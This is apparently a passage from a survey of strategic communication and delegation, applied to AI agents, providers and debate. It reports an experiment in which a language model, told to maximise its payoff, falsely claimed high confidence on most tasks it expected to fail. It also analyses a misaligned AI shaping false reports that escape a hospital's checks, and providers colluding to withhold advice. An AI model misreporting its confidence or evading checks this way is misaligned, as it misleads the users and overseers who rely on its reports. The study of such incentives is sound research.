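More trust can lead to more bluffing. Suppose the user thinks the agent is honest with probability 0.9 and able with probability 0.9. One failure lowers the probability of honesty only to 0.75, and she will still delegate the next time it reports "high". The agent then risks nothing by bluffing, so it bluffs on every hard task, no matter how patient it is.

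An agent can also gain by understating its confidence, but only if the user takes "low" to be at least as good a sign of an easy task as "high". Honest agents make this difficult because they report all their easy tasks as "high". Strategic agents can reverse the meaning of the reports only if they outnumber honest agents. In such an equilibrium, they report every easy task as "low" and some hard tasks as "high". If 30 percent of agents are honest, the strategic ones must report at least 43 percent of hard tasks as "high".

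### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, play the agent. They told it the rules, the user's beliefs about it and its true chance of success on the task, which was either 0.85 or 0.15. It had to report one of these two numbers. Since it had been told the true number, any false report came from its response to the incentives and not from poor self-knowledge. They tested 25 combinations of beliefs at each of four values of δ, for 100 situations in all, and collected about 4,000 answers.

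The model reported high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. In 75 of the 100 situations, it falsely reported high confidence at least half the time. It almost never understated its confidence, and it reported its confidence correctly on 98 percent of easy tasks.

It also bluffed less than a perfect player would. When the only equilibrium was to bluff on every hard task, it did so 72 percent of the time. Its bluffing increased once δ passed the threshold, as theory predicts for an agent that could lose the user's trust by failing. But the same increase occurred when its reputation was secure, where theory predicts constant bluffing.

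The model's own forecasts help to explain this. Before choosing a report, it had to state the payoff it expected from each option in both rounds. When the user was certain to delegate after a "high" report, the model put the chance of delegation at 68 percent on average. When its reputation could survive a failure, the next fee was guaranteed, but the model forecast less than half of that fee. When its forecasts gave the two reports different expected values, it chose the report with the higher value 95 percent of the time.

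In a second test the model had to judge its own chances. Arghal and colleagues gave it multiple-choice mathematics questions, once with a plain request for an answer and a confidence level, and once as part of the game. The combined results cover 1,088 pairs of answers:

| | Plain request | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Share of answers correct | 0.73 | 0.67 |
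| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Share correct when confidence was at least 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

The gap between confidence and accuracy nearly doubled, from about 0.10 to 0.19, more because accuracy fell than because confidence rose. The researchers could not determine why the model answered worse in the game. The third row is therefore better evidence that the reports themselves became less useful, since users rely on them to tell right answers from wrong ones.

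### What the bluffing costs the user

Arghal and colleagues measured the user's loss as a share of what she would gain by using an honest agent instead of doing everything herself. A naive user, who takes every report at face value, loses 68 percent of that gain. Of this loss, 71 percent comes from information that the reports no longer contain, which no user can recover. She could avoid the other 29 percent if she knew how strategic agents report and what share of agents are strategic.

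A single round shows why knowing how often agents bluff helps the user so little. Suppose half of 100 tasks are easy, and half of the agents are strategic and bluff on 56 percent of hard tasks. If all agents were honest, the user would gain 0.25 on each of the 50 easy tasks, or 12.5 in total. Bluffs lead her to delegate 14 hard tasks as well, and she loses 0.45 on each, or 6.3 in total, which is about half of her gain. If she knew exactly how often agents bluffed, she would work out that a "high" report meant a 70 percent chance of success. That is still above the 60 percent she needs for delegating to be worthwhile, so she would keep delegating and lose just as much.

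A larger share of able agents reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. If every agent is strategic, a naive user is better off without them unless at least 64 percent are able. Even if all are able, she loses 36 percent of the gain that honest agents would have given her.

These figures come from a simulated game and depend on its design. The prompt told the model that it was a strategic agent and instructed it to maximise its payoff, so the experiment measures how it misreports when given that aim. Training that rewards engagement might or might not give a deployed assistant such an aim. The user was a formula that applied Bayes' rule, and Arghal and colleagues tested only one model. The results also varied with the wording of the prompt. The rate of 56 percent comes from the version with the least bluffing, and in another version it was 86 percent. The naive user's loss was as high as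 85 percent across the versions.

The loss calculation also applies the measured bluffing rate to less able agents, although the prompt described the model as able. In 20 situations where a different prompt described it as less able, the model bluffed 11 percentage points less often, so the estimated loss is probably somewhat too high. The model never played a second round, and about two thirds of the naive user's loss comes from that round. The researchers assumed that strategic agents would always claim high confidence there, as they do in equilibrium.

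## Consulting several advisers

A user who relies on one AI agent learns whether it was bluffing only after giving it the task. If a second adviser knows the same facts, she can compare their answers before she decides. In example A, suppose the department head has a deputy who also knows what the project needs and wants 0.1 more than that. The finance director asks each separately for a figure and grants the lower one.

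If the project needs 0.5 and the deputy says so, the head gains nothing by asking for 0.6, because the director will still grant 0.5. If he asks for less, he gets less. Each does best to tell the truth as long as the other does, so there is an equilibrium in which the director learns exactly what the project needs, however large their bias. The head alone could tell her only whether the need was above or below 0.3.

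### What to believe when advisers disagree

Nobody lies in this equilibrium, so when the two figures differ, the cause could just as well be an honest mistake. The director's rule instead treats the higher figure as a lie. Suppose she thinks either man is equally likely to have misread the file, so she grants 0.55 when she hears 0.5 and 0.6. A head whose project needs 0.5 can then ask for 0.7 and get 0.6, which is exactly what he wants, so honest reporting is no longer an equilibrium.

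Suppose the deputy is replaced by a controller who wants 0.1 less than the project needs. The head says 0.6 and the controller says 0.5. Either the need is 0.5 and the head is lying, or it is 0.6 and the controller is lying. With any grant between 0.4 and 0.7, at least one of these lies would benefit the adviser who told it. To deter both, the director has to grant 0.4 or less, or 0.7 or more, although neither adviser reported a need that low or that high.

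Marco Battaglini objected to equilibria of this kind in 2002. He required the receiver's beliefs after the advisers disagree to be close to those she would hold if each adviser had a tiny chance of observing the wrong state (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2011, *Experimental Implementations and Robustness of Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*). Full revelation fails this test when the advisers know only a single number.

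### Hearing one adviser after the other

In *A model of expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied a receiver who consults two experts in turn, with the second hearing what the first says. They prove that the receiver never benefits from consulting both if the experts are biased in the same direction. For example, if the head asks for 0.6 when the project needs 0.5, the deputy, who also wants 0.6, repeats the figure, so granting the lower of the two requests no longer protects the receiver.

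Experts with opposed biases do help, because the second has a reason to object when the first exaggerates. The difficulty is stopping the second from also objecting when the first tells the truth. In example A, this rule works for most of the scale. The head speaks first and either names a figure of at least 0.2 or says the project needs less. If he names a figure, the controller can accept it or propose one at least 0.2 lower, and the director grants whatever the controller proposes.

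Suppose the project needs 0.5, so the controller would like 0.4. If the head asks for 0.5, the controller can accept it or propose 0.3. Both are 0.1 away from what he wants, so he has no reason to object. If the head asks for 0.55, the controller prefers to propose 0.35, and if the head asks for 0.7, he proposes 0.4. In both cases, the head would have done better to ask for 0.5.

The director learns the exact need whenever it is at least 0.2, and otherwise grants 0.1. Her expected loss is 0.0007, compared with 0.031 when she hears only from the head. She can't extend the rule to the bottom of the scale, because she can't cut a claim of 0.1 by 0.2. If she let the controller cut it to zero, he would do so even when the claim was true. Krishna and Morgan prove that no equilibrium reveals everything when each expert speaks once, but that a longer debate in which the first expert can reply to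 the second may reveal everything.

The biases also have to be moderate. In a working-paper version of *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) add that a cabinet of extremists is of no value. Suppose the judge in example B hears two extremists, a prosecutor who always wants a conviction and a defence lawyer who always wants an acquittal, and neither can prove anything. Both know whether the defendant is guilty, but their aims don't depend on it, so the contest between them is the same for every defendant and leads to conviction equally often for the guilty and the innocent. The judge does no better than if she had acquitted everyone without listening.

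### Asking each adviser a different question

Battaglini showed that a receiver can get honest reports from biased advisers when the decision has more than one dimension. She lets each adviser influence only the part of the decision on which his interests do not conflict with hers.

Suppose a minister has to set spending on roads and schools. Her ideal amounts are 100 for roads and 200 for schools, but only her two advisers know this. The first adviser wants 30 more than that for each. The second wants 30 more for roads and the same amount for schools. Each of the three has a loss equal to the sum of the squared differences between actual spending and their own ideal amounts.

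She asks the first adviser how much roads need and the second how much roads and schools need together. She then gives roads the first adviser's figure and schools the rest of the total.

If the second adviser truthfully says 300, every extra unit the first adviser claims for roads comes out of schools. Telling the truth leaves the first adviser 30 short on each, a loss of 1,800. If he claimed 110 for roads, he would be 20 short there and 40 short on schools, a loss of 2,000. The second adviser would like more for roads, but the first has already fixed that figure. If the second inflated the total, all the extra money would go to schools, where he doesn't want it. Both therefore tell the truth, and they would still do so if each 30 were 3,000.

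The advisers' biases must point in different directions. If both wanted 30 more for each budget, the minister could trust either of them on how to divide a total, but neither on how large the total should be.

Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi pointed out in 2008 that another difficulty arises when some states are impossible. If the first adviser says that roads need 200 and the second says that the total is 150, their reports together imply that schools need −50, which is impossible. The minister then knows that someone has lied or made a mistake, and full revelation again depends on how she responds.

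### Laboratory tests with two advisers

Lai and colleagues turned Battaglini's idea into a game with four equally likely states, each combining left or right with up or down. They recruited 260 students at National Taiwan University and had them play one of four versions for 50 rounds, with fixed roles and random partners. In the main version, two senders saw the state and each recommended one of four actions to a receiver. The payoffs when the state was left and up were as follows:

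| Receiver's action | First sender | Second sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, up | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Left, down | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, up | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Right, down | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Neither sender wants the same outcome as the receiver. But if the second sender truthfully reveals "up", the first can only choose between the two "up" rows, and he prefers left, as the receiver does. Likewise, if the first truthfully reveals "left", the second prefers up. The other states work the same way, so the receiver should believe the first sender about left and right and the second about up and down.

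Students worked this out without being told. In the last 30 rounds, receivers chose the best action 73 percent of the time with two senders, compared with 45 percent in a version with only the first sender. Theory predicted 100 percent with two senders and about 50 percent with one. In the final two rounds, the rate with two senders was 85 percent. When the first sender recommended left and down and the second recommended right and up, receivers chose left and up 84 percent of the time. They took left from the first sender and up from the second because those were the parts of the advice they could trust.

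The single senders also gave almost no information about up and down, where their interests conflicted with the receiver's. This is unusual because senders in most cheap-talk experiments reveal more than theory predicts. Lai and colleagues speculate that being able to tell the truth about one thing satisfied the senders' urge to be truthful.

They then tested what happens when advice can point to an impossible state. In one version, the first sender could say only "left" or "right" and the second only "up" or "down". Another version was the same except that the state right and down never occurred, so a receiver who heard "right" and "down" knew that at least one sender had lied. To deter such lies, she would have to respond to those messages by choosing left and up at least half the time, as if both senders had lied.

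No receiver did this. They chose right and up about as often as left and down, which was sensible because one of the two was usually correct. As a result, when the state was left and down, a first sender could expect 25 points for saying "right" and 20 for telling the truth. Full revelation with messages taken literally fell from 80 percent of cases to 60. It fell no further partly because 19 of the 44 senders were honest more than 70 percent of the time in the state where lying earned more.

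These results support Battaglini's objection to equilibria that rely on strange beliefs. They are less informative about ordinary advice, because the students could see the payoffs on their screens throughout, whereas a minister usually has to guess each adviser's bias before deciding what to ask him.

### When committed advisers compete

The two lawyers in example B, who were useless when they could only talk, become very useful if each commits to an investigation and the judge sees both results. Without a rival, the prosecutor wins convictions in 60 out of 100 cases, and half of the people convicted are innocent.

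Suppose the defence lawyer can commission a further test on those 60. He would benefit from proving that just one of them is guilty. Only 29 of the remaining 59 would then be guilty, which is just under half, so the judge would acquit them all. Convictions would fall from 60 to 1. The prosecutor would respond by proving one of the 59 innocent. That would leave 29 guilty out of 58, and the judge would convict all 58.

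As long as any group of defendants remains in doubt, one of the lawyers can gain by revealing a little more about that group, so the only equilibrium is full revelation. This argument holds only if each lawyer can add any evidence he likes to what the other's investigation produces.

Competition does not always have this effect. If both lawyers were prosecutors, neither would want to add anything to the investigation that wins 60 convictions, and the judge would gain nothing from a second prosecutor. Full disclosure by both is also an equilibrium, because neither can hide what the other reveals. Gentzkow and Kamenica used this reasoning to show that a fully revealing equilibrium exists whenever at least two senders can reveal everything, but the senders may not reach that equilibrium.

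The advisers also have to take each other into account. In an example from *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, two thirds of defendants are guilty, and each lawyer designs his investigation as if the other did not exist. Without evidence, the judge would convict everyone, so the prosecutor reveals nothing. The defence lawyer chooses a test that reports "innocent" for every innocent defendant and for half of the guilty ones. The judge acquits whenever the test reports "innocent", and she is right in two thirds of cases, just as often as if she had convicted everyone.

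### A market of misaligned AI systems

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* studies when competition between AI providers can give a user what a perfectly aligned system would. Each provider commits to a rule for how its model converses. The user learns the rules, talks to the models and then acts. The providers care about what she does, not about whether she uses their model.

The main assumption is that some weighted combination of the providers' interests comes close to the user's. Let u(a, y) be her payoff from action a in state y, and let U₁ to U_k be the payoffs of the k providers. There must be weights w, none of them negative and together equal to 1, and a constant c such that for every action and every state

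|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

A smaller ε means the market as a whole is better aligned, even if no single provider is well aligned. The user doesn't need to know the weights, which appear only in the proof.

The paper's example is a doctor who consults assistants built or sponsored by drug companies. Suppose half of her patients need drug A and half need drug B. Her payoff is 1 if she prescribes the right drug and 0 if she prescribes the wrong one. Each assistant gets the same payoff as the doctor, plus 2 whenever she prescribes its company's drug, so its payoff is highest if she prescribes that drug to everyone. But she always prescribes one of the two drugs, so the assistants' average payoff is always her payoff plus 1, and the condition holds exactly, with ε = 0.

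If the doctor always chose correctly, each company would get an average of 1 for the patient's health and 1 from sales, for a total of 2. Whenever she makes mistakes, the two companies' payoffs add up to less than 4, so at least one company gets less than 2. That company could get 2 by switching to a completely honest assistant, which the doctor would follow. Therefore, no outcome in which she makes mistakes can be an equilibrium.

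The general proof works the same way. In equilibrium, no provider gains by switching to the rule that is best for the user. Adding these inequalities with weights w shows that the user's payoff is at most 2ε below what that rule would give her. A single misaligned sender helps much less. In the model by Yachbes and Tardos, its advice removes at most half of the human's mistakes.

The paper proves three versions of the result. All three assume the condition above, and all three apply to every equilibrium.

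| How the user behaves | Further assumption | What she is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Consults every model and responds perfectly | One perfectly aligned model could teach her which action is best | Within 2ε of the best decision given all that she and the models know |
| States her beliefs honestly in each round, then chooses better actions more often but not always | Her information and the models' are substitutes | The same, minus further losses from estimation and imperfect choice |
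| Tests every model, then uses only the best one | None | Within 2ε of what one perfectly aligned model would give her |

"Substitutes" means, roughly, that her own information is less useful to her once she also has the models' information. In the second version, she chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to the power of λ times its expected payoff. Choosing randomly lowers her expected payoff by at most (log |A|)/λ, where |A| is the number of actions. A large λ makes this loss small but magnifies errors in her estimates, so the conversation has to be long enough to make those errors tiny.

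The guarantee is weak for conversations of realistic length. With two actions and payoffs from 0 to 1, the formula requires more than 10²³ rounds to limit the loss from random choice to 0.1 and the loss from estimation to about 0.14. Real conversations may do much better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't show that they will.

The third version is the most practical. An employer can test several models on cases with known answers and sign a contract with one. She doesn't have to combine conflicting advice or work out each provider's motives, but she must measure accurately how well each model would serve her.

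### Do real models satisfy the condition?

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* tests the assumption by comparing individual models with weighted combinations of them. In one test, a language model with a prompt about common-sense morality played the user and scored 1,000 ethical scenarios. The same model, given 100 rephrased versions of the prompt, played the providers. In another test, the user's preferences were average human ratings of films. The best non-negative weighting had a squared error about 52 percent lower than the best single provider's on ethics, and 75 percent lower on films.

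A simple average of the providers worked badly, and on films it did worse than the best single provider. A market can therefore satisfy the condition even when a majority vote among its models would mislead the user. In a test with real survey answers and nine language models, weighted combinations of the models again matched individual people's opinions better than any single model did.

These tests measure average error, while the theorems require a small error for every action in every state. The tests also use a model's scores as a stand-in for its provider's interests. But a company might sell a model that rates films much as people do and still want users to watch the films the company owns.

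The researchers also simulated the third version of the game, with up to six providers and a handful of states. The user's payoff never fell below the theoretical limit and was often well above it. Moving from one provider to two usually brought a large gain. The researchers chose the providers' payoffs, and the simulated providers took turns looking for profitable changes, so the simulations check the theorem more than they describe a real market.

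### What could defeat the competition

A bias that every provider shares does not cancel out. Suppose the doctor can also prescribe nothing, and each drug company gains 1 when she chooses its drug, loses 1 when she chooses its rival's, and gains another 0.5 when she prescribes any drug. Averaging removes the gains and losses between rivals but leaves the 0.5. The best choice of c then gives ε = 0.25, so the theorem guarantees only that she loses no more than half the value of a correct treatment. Competition among AI providers would likewise offer weak protection if they all wanted people to spend more time or money on AI.

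The theorem assumes that each provider acts alone, which rules out collusion. If the two drug companies earn equal profits per prescription, they have nothing to gain from colluding, because their joint payoff is highest when the doctor gets every case right. But suppose company A earns 4 on each sale and company B earns 1. Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 still satisfy the condition exactly. If most patients need drug A, a doctor who hears nothing useful prescribes it to everyone. For each patient who needs drug B, silence then raises A's payoff from 1 to 4 and lowers B's from 2 to 0. A can pay B 2.5 to keep quiet, which leaves both better off.

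Honest providers can still all be wrong about the same thing. The theorems compare the user's decision with the best one possible given the models' information, so they don't guarantee anything about facts that every model gets wrong. Suppose two models are each right 75 percent of the time on a question with two equally likely answers. If their errors are independent, they are right 90 percent of the time when they agree. If they always make the same errors, their agreement adds no information, and they are still right only 75 percent of the time.

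Independence also matters for alignment. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* suggests that if developers all try to align their models with the user's interests and make random errors, the errors will average out. By its formula, with ten actions and ten states, 415 independently drawn models would be enough to reduce ε to 0.1 with 95 percent probability. But developers who train on similar data with similar methods are likely to make similar errors, and adding more such models would not remove the part of the error they share.

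The user's task may be the hardest to carry out. In the first version, she has to know each model's rule, choose her questions accordingly and draw the right conclusion from all the answers together. The paper acknowledges that both this and the providers' search for an equilibrium may require an unrealistic amount of computation. It also notes that if models come to keep more memory and change over time, cheap talk may describe them better than commitment does.

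### When providers serve many users

The results so far concern a single user, or many with the same interests. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) lets users' interests differ. It compares providers that can commit to a separate rule for each user with providers that must offer everyone the same model, for example when anyone can download its weights.

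Suppose two firms are deciding which of many markets to enter, and each will stay out if it learns nothing. Provider 1 gains 1/3 if firm 1 picks the right market and 2/3 if firm 2 stays out. Provider 2 gains 1/3 if firm 2 picks the right market and 2/3 if firm 1 stays out. Suppose also that each provider must give both firms the same information. If both providers stay silent, each gets 2/3. A provider that revealed the right market would inform both firms and get only 1/3, so there is an equilibrium in which both providers stay silent and neither firm learns anything.

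With personalised models, provider 1 can inform firm 1 without informing firm 2, and provider 2 can do the opposite, so both firms learn the truth. Collina and colleagues prove that this happens in every equilibrium, up to small errors, if two conditions hold. First, each provider's payoff must be a sum of parts, one for each user. Second, for each user, some weighted combination of the providers' parts for that user must be close to the user's payoff. The benchmark is what an aligned provider could tell the user from the information that the relevant providers have in common.

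A provider that must treat everyone alike needs stronger incentives. It is enough that its payoff is close to a weighted sum of the users' payoffs and that it can reveal everything it knows. Even then, a new user can leave existing users worse off. In one example, a user gets 1 for the right choice and 2/3 for opting out. The only provider informs her fully until a second user arrives whom it would prefer to opt out. It then tells neither user anything, and the first user's payoff drops to 2/3. In the personalised market, existing users keep their guarantees when a new user arrives.

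Collina and colleagues tested both conditions on opinion surveys, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers. The condition for personalised models fitted better, and its fit improved with more models. The stronger condition, for a shared model, had a fitting error about 30 to 40 percent larger, but poor coverage was a bigger problem. The guarantee for a shared model allows a loss of 2ε divided by the weight the provider gives the user. When people were grouped by political ideology, even the best single model's lowest weight for any group was only about 1/7. At that weight, an ε of 0.05 would allow a loss of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding one or two models improved coverage greatly.

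This argument supports personalisation only in a competitive market. A single provider that knows each user well can tailor its messages to exploit her, and she has no other provider to turn to.

### AI debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a more direct contest called AI safety via debate, in which two AI systems take turns arguing about a claim and a human judge picks the winner. Each system is rewarded only for winning, so one gains exactly what the other loses. They hoped that honesty would be the best strategy because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

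The providers in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* care about which actions the user takes, rather than about winning an argument, and they may share some of her aims and some of each other's. The paper therefore presents its model as extending debate to many systems and to decisions with more than two options.

Debate also differs from the courtroom in which both lawyers only talk. That judge learned nothing because she could not check their claims, so a false denial worked as well as a true one. To expose a lie, a debater needs to lead the judge to a point she can check herself. In theoretical work from 2024 and 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras studied on which problems an honest debater with limited computing power can win when the judge can answer only a limited number of questions. Even on such problems, an opponent will expose only errors it can recognise, and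 two debaters built from the same model may miss the same ones.

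## What the receiver can change: delegation, mediators and limits on influence

The finance director in example A has so far set the budget herself, using what others tell her to estimate what the project needs. She could instead let the department head set it. He would always take 0.1 more than the project needs, so she would lose 0.1², or 0.01, which is less than a third of the 0.031 she loses on average under cheap talk. The head's own expected loss would fall from 0.041 to zero.

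Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that a decision-maker does better to delegate than to listen, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with her uncertainty. In example A, grants under delegation are always too high by the same small amount, b, so her loss is b². Under cheap talk with N intervals, the grants are right on average but respond only roughly to the need, and her loss is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. Whenever talk is informative, N is at least 2, so the second term alone is at least b² and delegation is better.

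This works only if the director keeps her promise not to interfere. When the head takes 0.6, she can infer that the project needs 0.5, and she would like to reclaim the extra 0.1. If he expected her to do so, he would take more, and they would be back to cheap talk. Dessein finds that even keeping a right of veto usually leaves the decision-maker worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. Repeated dealings can help her keep the promise. In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2004) study a decision-maker who deals with one adviser after another, and find that the best arrangements resemble ones real organisations use.

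### A budget with a ceiling

The director can improve on full delegation by setting a ceiling c. A head who wants more than c then takes c. Raising the ceiling slightly affects only these heads, and it raises all their grants together. The director gains from this if they need more than c on average and loses if they need less, so the best ceiling equals their average need. They are the heads who need between c − b and 1, which gives

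c = (c − b + 1)/2, so c = 1 − b

With a bias of 0.1, the ceiling is 0.9, or $900,000. Heads who need less than 0.8 still take 0.1 too much, which adds 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 to the director's expected loss. The others get 0.9, which adds 0.2³/12, or about 0.0007. The total is about 0.0087. For any bias b up to 1/2, the expected loss is b² − 4b³/3.

Wolitzky credits this result to Bengt Holmström (1977) and to Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano (1991). He adds that banning amounts in the middle of the range would only make the grants less accurate. If the director forbade anything between 0.4 and 0.6, half of the heads affected would take 0.4 and half 0.6. Their grants would still be 0.1 too high on average but would match their needs less closely, and her expected loss would rise by about 0.0007.

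She can't do better by drawing the grant at random either. Suppose she wants to cut the average grant by 0.05 for heads who need less than 0.5. They would respond by claiming slightly more, unless she made higher claims riskier by randomizing the grant. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) shows how to compare the two effects. The cut would reduce her loss by about 0.004, while the added risk would increase it by at least 0.0375. The paper proves that the simple ceiling is the best of all such rules in this setting.

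Spending limits work in much the same way. Amador and Bagwell (2013) cite Holmström's observation that organisations often let an agent choose freely within a range. Alonso and Matouschek (2008) show in *Optimal delegation* that a single range is also best in a wider class of problems, provided the two sides' preferences are similar enough.

### Why an unreliable channel can improve advice

A director who has no authority to delegate the decision can still get better advice if some of the head's messages get lost. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) gives an example with a bias of 0.1. In an equivalent version, a head who needs less than 0.04 sends nothing, one who needs between 0.04 and 0.32 writes "modest", and one who needs more writes "large". One letter in 126 gets lost, and the director can't tell whether a missing letter was lost or never sent.

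If she hears nothing, the need is probably tiny, but it may be large and the letter lost, so she grants the average need in these cases, 0.1. She grants 0.18 for "modest" and 0.66 for "large". A head who needs 0.04 wants 0.14, which is halfway between 0.1 and 0.18, so he is indifferent between those two grants. A head who needs 0.32 wants 0.42 and is likewise indifferent between 0.18 and 0.66. So no head wants to depart from the rule.

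With a perfect postal service, this equilibrium would collapse. The director would infer from silence that the need was below 0.04 and would grant only 0.02, so heads who needed very little would write "modest" instead. When letters can be lost, silence may also come from a head with a greater need, so the director grants more than 0.02 and the heads who need very little are willing to stay silent.

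The director's expected loss falls from 37/1200 to 36/1200, or from 0.0308 to 0.0300. Blume and colleagues divide the change into three parts. The finer division of needs reduces her loss by 0.0028. Missing the information in the lost letters adds 0.0004, and her uncertainty about what silence means adds another 0.0015.

Roger Myerson earlier described the same effect with a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. A neutral mediator can also produce it by hearing the head in private and recommending a grant that the director is free to reject. The mediator has to add some randomness. Goltsman and colleagues point out that only passing on the head's message, or leaving parts of it out, is useless here because the head could do that himself.

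They also find the limit of what any mediator can achieve. Let ℓ₀ be the expected loss of a head whose project needs nothing. Their argument implies that

director's expected loss = (b(1 − b) + ℓ₀)/3

The formula combines two requirements. The head must be willing to report his true need, which restricts how his expected loss can change as the need rises. The director must be willing to follow each recommendation, so each grant must equal the average need in the cases where it is recommended. The two requirements leave only ℓ₀ undetermined.

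With a bias of 0.1, the formula reproduces the director's losses of 0.083 under babbling, where ℓ₀ is 0.16, and 0.031 with two words, where ℓ₀ is 0.0025. A mediator does best by giving a head who needs nothing exactly the grant he wants. This reduces ℓ₀ to zero and the director's loss to b(1 − b)/3, or 0.03. The lost letters already achieve this, because the director responds to silence with a grant of 0.1, the amount that head wants.

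If the bias is at most 1/8, a longer conversation can do as well as the best mediator. Wolitzky gives an example from Krishna and Morgan for a bias of 0.1. The head first says whether the project needs more than 0.2. If it doesn't, the director grants 0.1. If it does, they hold a lottery that neither can rig. Each names a number from 0 to 8 at the same time, and they divide the sum by 9. If the remainder is 4 or less, which happens with probability 5/9, the head also says whether the need is above 0.4, and the director grants 0.7 if it is and 0.3 if it isn't. Otherwise she grants 0.6.

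A head who needs 0.2 wants 0.3. If he claims to need more than 0.2, he may get 0.3, but he may also get 0.6. This risk makes him willing to accept 0.1. Her expected loss is again 0.03.

The following table gives the director's expected loss under each arrangement:

| Bias | No advice | Cheap talk, one message | Best mediator | Full delegation | Delegation up to 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
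| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.053 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.070 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.080 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

At a bias of 0.1, a mediator hardly helps, while delegation removes two thirds of the loss. Mediation helps more when the bias is above 1/4, where ordinary talk conveys nothing and full delegation gives the adviser too much control. Even there, mediation does worse than delegation with the right ceiling. Both sides must also trust the mediator to follow the random rule. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a go-between with aims of his own, and shows that full delegation can do worse than listening to a junior official through a senior one who is biased the other way.

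### When the director should keep the decision

Full delegation is worse than no advice once b² exceeds 1/12, a bias of about 0.29. With a ceiling, delegation remains useful until the bias reaches 0.5. At that point the ceiling is also 0.5, and every head wants at least that much, so they all take 0.5.

The choice also depends on how much the director already knows. If she can narrow the need down to a range of width w by herself, her expected loss from deciding alone is w²/12. With a bias of 0.1, full delegation is worthwhile only if that range is wider than about 0.35.

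These calculations assume that she knows the bias. Suppose the head is equally likely to want 0.1 or 0.5 more than the project needs. With full delegation she would then lose 0.13 on average, which is worse than ignoring him. The best single ceiling, about 0.64, reduces her average loss to 0.057. If she knew his bias, she would set the ceiling at 0.9 for the smaller bias and 0.5 for the larger, and lose 0.046 on average.

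If the decision-maker doesn't know which way the adviser leans, she may need to set a floor as well as a ceiling on his choices, as Laussel and Long (2019) find for voters who are unsure of a politician's preferences. She could also let him choose among several sets of limits, but Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, shows that a decision-maker who dislikes large errors strongly enough should offer every adviser the same discretion. Semenov finds that she should generally give the adviser less discretion if he might know less than she thinks.

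With squared losses, an overspend of 0.1 does little harm, but some mistakes are irreversible. Suppose an AI agent manages a woman's files, and each decision it makes saves her the equivalent of $1. Once in 1,000 decisions it deletes something she would have kept, at a cost of $5,000. If she delegates everything, she loses about $4 per decision on average. If she lets the agent do anything except delete files, she keeps nearly all of the savings. Like the director's ceiling, the ban removes the choices on which disagreement does the most harm.

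A veto can also be more useful than it was in Dessein's analysis. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* describes an agent who would carry out poor projects if left alone, but drops them if someone can veto them. It finds that if such projects are likely enough, a veto is better than delegation for any feasible degree of conflict.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) makes a similar distinction for AI systems. To delegate every decision to a system, people need its values to match theirs almost perfectly. Delegating one type of problem can make sense even with moderate misalignment, if the system is sufficiently more accurate than they are or can do things they can't. The department head fits the second case because his bias is small and known, and he controls only one budget.

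### An AI system that may be a friend or an enemy

Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, study a harder case, in which an AI system's aims are either the same as the user's or the opposite, and the user doesn't know which. Their main example is a hospital deciding which patients to give a risky treatment. The hospital gains 1 for each treated patient who needs the treatment, loses 1 for each treated patient who doesn't, and gets nothing for untreated patients.

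The hospital knows from its records what share of patients in each subgroup, such as an age group, need the treatment. It can also give the AI other patient attributes, such as diet or recent travel, without knowing how they relate to the need for treatment. The AI reports how likely patients with each attribute are to need treatment, and the hospital treats those whose reported probability is at least 1/2.

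An aligned AI reports the truth, while a misaligned one knows the truth but chooses the report that does the most harm. The hospital can catch a misaligned AI only if its report contradicts the records, so to go undetected, a false report must give the right number of patients who need treatment in each subgroup. Lin and Liu's used-car dealer faced the same restriction when buyers could see only how many cars received each grade.

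Suppose 40 of every 100 patients need treatment, and the hospital gives the AI an attribute that divides the 100 into groups of 40 and 60. In fact, everyone in the smaller group needs treatment and nobody in the larger group does.

| | Reported need in the group of 40 | Reported need in the group of 60 | Hospital treats | Hospital's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | 100% | 0% | the 40 who need it | +40 |
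| Misaligned AI | 0% | 67% | the 60 who don't | −60 |

Both reports imply that 40 patients need treatment, so the hospital can't tell from its records which is false. Without the AI, it would treat nobody, because 40 percent is less than half, and its payoff would be 0.

The hospital can limit the damage by choosing an attribute that separates only a few patients from the rest. Suppose 25 percent of patients need treatment and the attribute singles out 1 percent. A misaligned AI can get the hospital to treat this 1 percent needlessly. It can't do the same for the other 99 percent, because it would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment, and the hospital knows from its records that only 25 percent of all patients do. The attribute also limits how much good an aligned AI can do, since it can correctly pick out at most 1 percent.

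### Trust, distrust and hedging

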